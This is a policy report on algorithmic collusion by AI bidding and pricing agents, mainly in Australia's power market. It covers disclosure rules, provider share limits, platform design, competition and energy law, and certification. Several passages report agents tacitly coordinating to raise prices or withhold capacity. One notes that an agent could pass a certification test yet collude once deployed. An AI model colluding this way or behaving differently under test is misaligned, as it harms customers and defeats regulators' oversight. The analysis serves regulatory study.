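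The AEMC recommends publishing only what is needed for efficient bidding. Its examples include releasing past bids later and publishing only the transmission limits currently restricting supply. Part of the concern is that companies can pay to use an offline copy of the market's dispatch program to work out how different bids would change the result.

The best evidence that disclosure can help people collude comes from petrol stations in Perth, where a government scheme published every station's price a day ahead. This made it easier for the companies to follow one another. AEMC cites research by Byrne and de Roos, who found that BP used price changes to lead its rivals towards a new pricing pattern, and that tacit collusion raised margins by up to 57%.

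AEMC's staff also warned against revealing how much energy a competitor could store. Their paper is dated July 2024, but WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* (2025) reports that it became public only in September 2025, two months after the market operator began publishing batteries' stored energy.

That reform seems to have helped batteries use their energy better, but bids from the same software also moved together more closely afterwards. Eschenbaum treats the two effects as a trade-off, because the same information produces both. Hiding that information completely would also make it harder for outsiders to check the market, and Eschenbaum's study depended on public bids. Publishing bids after a delay of days or weeks would preserve most of their value for research.

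The effect of a disclosure rule may depend on the market. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) derives the conditions under which agents that set prices learn the Nash equilibrium, and finds that these conditions depend on both the available information and the market. An operator should therefore simulate a rule change with learning agents before adopting it.

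### Limits on one provider's share

If shared software causes rivals to hold back, an operator could limit how much capacity one software provider may run. The Australian study found restraint only where a provider's share of near-margin battery capacity was above about 30%. That share changes every five minutes, so a practical limit would have to be based on installed capacity. Eschenbaum estimates that near-margin shares of 30% to 70% correspond to roughly 20% to 60% of a region's installed battery capacity, so the limit would be around 20% of installed capacity.

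A limit of this kind would address a problem that ownership rules don't cover. In the intervals where the study detected restraint, an average of 2.2 separate companies owned the provider's near-margin batteries, and 83% of the profit that restraint protected went to companies other than the one holding back.

Owners would probably have alternatives. *Bidding algorithms*, a post in the newsletter Currently Speaking, describes relatively low barriers to entry for bidding software and lists newer providers that compete with Tesla and Fluence. But some owners would have to give up the product they consider best, and the replacement might run their batteries less well. Two providers could also meet the limit without making bids more independent, by buying the same forecast or licensing the same program under different names.

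A threshold from one working paper is a weak basis for a fixed limit on shares, particularly as the study may have missed restraint at lower shares. A limit would also do nothing about separately trained agents that learn to collude with one another. Recording which software submits each bid would be an easier first step. AEMC suggests requiring bids to state whether the participant used AI or an autobidder. If bids also named the provider, a regulator could calculate shares directly.

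### Rules that steer demand

Online platforms can also try to make collusion harder through their choice of which sellers customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. The simplest version shows customers only the cheapest offers. In simulations with Q-learners, this did not always prevent collusion, because the agents could take turns being the cheapest and still share the profit.

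A stronger version rewards a seller for past price cuts. A seller that undercuts the others keeps its advantage as long as its price stays low, and a rival has to do more than match that price to win customers back. Retaliation then costs the rival more and takes less away from the seller that cut its price. This version disrupted the agents' turn-taking and led to low prices. In theory, such rules can help customers even if sellers are infinitely patient.

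In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022) trained a reinforcement learning agent to set a platform's rules for which offers to display. It trained against simulated sellers that kept adapting to its choices. The agent learned rules that prevented collusion, and these rules still served customers well when sellers had different costs or behaved differently from those in training.

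Marketplaces for cloud computing or wireless service could use similar rules. A power grid operator has less freedom because it already takes the cheapest offers first, and favouring a generator for its past prices would sometimes mean rejecting cheaper power. Learned rules would add another difficulty, because companies investing in plants expected to last for decades need to know how the operator will choose among those plants.

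### What competition law requires

Market rules can discourage collusion without the proof that competition law usually requires. In the United States, the main ban on collusion applies to agreements between competitors, and courts look for a "meeting of the minds." Tai notes that this may be impossible to establish when agents never communicate. European law also prohibits concerted practices, in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement, but independently adapting to a rival's public prices is generally lawful.

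Australia similarly bans concerted practices, as well as cartels and the misuse of market power. Chan (2021) argues that it is unclear whether any of these bans covers algorithmic collusion in the power market. No Australian court had tested the question when the AEMC prepared its warning.

| Jurisdiction | What the main ban on collusion requires | What energy rules add |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An agreement | Wholesale rates must be just and reasonable, and operators can replace some excessive offers |
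| European Union | An agreement or concerted practice | A ban on market manipulation and duties for firms that trade with algorithms |
| Australia | A cartel agreement or concerted practice | Bans on misleading bids and on bidding to distort spot prices |

Under the American energy rules, the market operator can reduce a generator's high price without proving why the generator asked for it. The rules are therefore useful against tacit collusion as well as market power, except when the seller is a battery and the operator has no reliable estimate of its costs.

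### Laws on shared pricing software

Competition law is easier to apply when rivals use the same software, because each has a contract with the provider. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, which sells software for setting rents. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old.

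California and New York both passed laws on shared pricing software in 2025. California's law applies across industries and covers software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade and pressuring another firm into adopting the recommended price. It also makes suing easier, since a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

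New York's law is stricter but narrower. It bars residential landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them, and it does not apply to electricity, bandwidth or computing.

California's law might cover software that prepares bids for competing batteries, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or pressure to adopt the software's prices. An owner that freely chose a popular autobidder and never discussed it with a rival would be hard to sue. Agents trained separately by different companies would fall outside both laws.

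### Energy-market duties in Europe

European energy regulators can examine trading software before they have evidence of an agreement to collude. Revised rules on wholesale energy trading, known as REMIT, took effect in May 2024. According to ACM's *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*, firms that trade with algorithms must notify regulators, set effective trading limits and keep records for five years of how they developed and used the software. ACM, the Dutch consumer and markets authority, can request these records and fine firms that break the rules.

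The duties mainly address manipulation, errors and market disruption. They don't make tacit collusion illegal, but they would preserve some of the evidence investigators need to distinguish it from failed learning. The value of that evidence would depend heavily on the quality of the records. After a later check of traders' documents, ACM's *Energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed* reported that firms had only limited procedures for developing, testing, approving and monitoring algorithms.

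In July 2024, ACM said it was also looking at whether algorithms could raise average prices, which it said might count as tacit collusion. Its evidence was limited because *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024) relied on interviews, a survey and other research, and did not analyse trading data or the algorithms themselves. Most of the algorithms traders described followed fixed rules, but self-learning ones were slowly becoming more common.

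The Dutch financial regulator, AFM, warned about self-learning trading algorithms in its annual review of market trends, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). In 2026, AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* called for a debate on whether authorities need further powers to act when interactions between models disrupt a market.

### Proposals to change Australian law

In the more detailed warning, AEMC staff concluded that Australia's power market was becoming more vulnerable to algorithmic collusion, and recommended a working group with the competition and energy regulators. They described three unattractive options: waiting for collusion to occur, paying for detection that might be prohibitively expensive, or banning software that could also reduce costs.

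Existing bidding rules leave room for tacit collusion. They prohibit false or misleading bids, but a company may change a bid because of a sincere belief, even an unlikely and unreasonable one. The rules also require companies to have staff available to respond to the operator. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) has heard of companies leaving an autobidder unattended overnight, which it considers a breach.

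Chan proposed requiring generators to tell the competition regulator when they start using AI or change their algorithms. It is hard to define what counts as a change, because an agent that learns from every five-minute interval may change 288 times a day, and its owner may not know which changes affect competition. Periodic reports on the agent's goals, inputs and results would be more practical than a notice of every update.

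Chan's other proposal would widen the ban on concerted practices. A regulator could rely on economic analysis of what happened and evidence that a company knew about the conduct and took no reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator would not have to look for communication between agents, but the case would depend more on the economic analysis, which has to distinguish collusion from market power and poor learning.

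Energy law may offer another route. Australia bans misconduct in its spot and contract markets under separate rules. The ACCC (2025), the competition regulator, said the government should review these bans if the market's design changed significantly. The spot-market ban requires bad faith or the purpose of distorting prices, which is hard to prove when an owner only told its software to maximise profit.

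A government-appointed panel led by Tim Nelson later considered the wider design of the market. WattClarity's *Final Nelson Review report and ministerial communique released* (2025) reports that energy ministers agreed in principle to the panel's core recommendations in December 2025. In March 2026, the Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocate, asked the energy regulator to monitor the risk of implicit collusion through AI bidding (*Submission in response to the AER’s consultation paper*, 2026).

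### Certifying agents before they bid

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues for approving agents instead of waiting to prosecute their owners. A certifier could test in a simulated market whether each agent punishes rivals or passes up profitable sales. AEMC cites a warning that regulators cannot expect companies to reset working algorithms just to test for collusion. Certification partly avoids this problem because developers have to train and test a new agent anyway.

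A certificate would be weak evidence of how an agent behaves with rivals it was not tested against. Many Q-learners collude only with the agents they trained with, so an agent could pass a test against unfamiliar rivals and still collude after months in the same market. An agent that would not collude in the market could also fail the test, because it might respond aggressively to an artificial rival that it would never meet there.

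For a language-model agent, the certificate would have to cover the complete set-up, not just the model, and expire after a major change. An agent that kept learning would need repeated tests. A large software company could afford these more easily than a new competitor, so badly designed certification could increase the concentration that other rules are meant to reduce.

### The case against acting early

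There is still little evidence of collusion in working infrastructure markets. The clearest case involves 19 Australian batteries, costs users a small fraction of their power bills and may reflect shared software more than learned restraint. A strict rule could easily cost more than that. Batteries have to change their bids often as prices and stored energy change, and AEMC notes that autobidders also let small generators operate with fewer staff. Reporting duties could discourage new companies from using autobidders.

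The industry makes a similar case, though it has an interest in the outcome. Fluence argues that Australian law already prohibits collusion and that power-market bidding systems work differently from pricing software in other industries. It says frequent changes to bids are a normal result of using fast, weather-dependent equipment. Tesla asked the government to see how the energy regulator's new monitoring of contract markets develops before changing the rules further. The Clean Energy Council, an industry body, was unconvinced by a proposal for the competition regulator to review algorithmic bidding tools.

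Price caps, contracts and existing checks on market power limit the harm, whatever causes it. But they have gaps where learning agents are spreading, because checks based on fuel costs don't suit batteries and checks based on ownership miss shared software.

Monitoring is also expensive. AEMC cites a count of well over a million bids in the Australian market in October 2021, and some companies change their bids several times within five minutes. A regulator could reduce the cost by examining only the intervals in which prices were unusually high or one provider ran much of the available capacity.

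The uncertainty is a reason to begin with rules that would be useful even if collusion proves rare. Records of which software prepared each bid would also help a regulator investigate errors and manipulation, and new transmission lines reduce ordinary market power. Fixed limits on providers, mandatory certification and bans on particular algorithms are harder to justify, because their drawbacks are more certain than the harm they would prevent.
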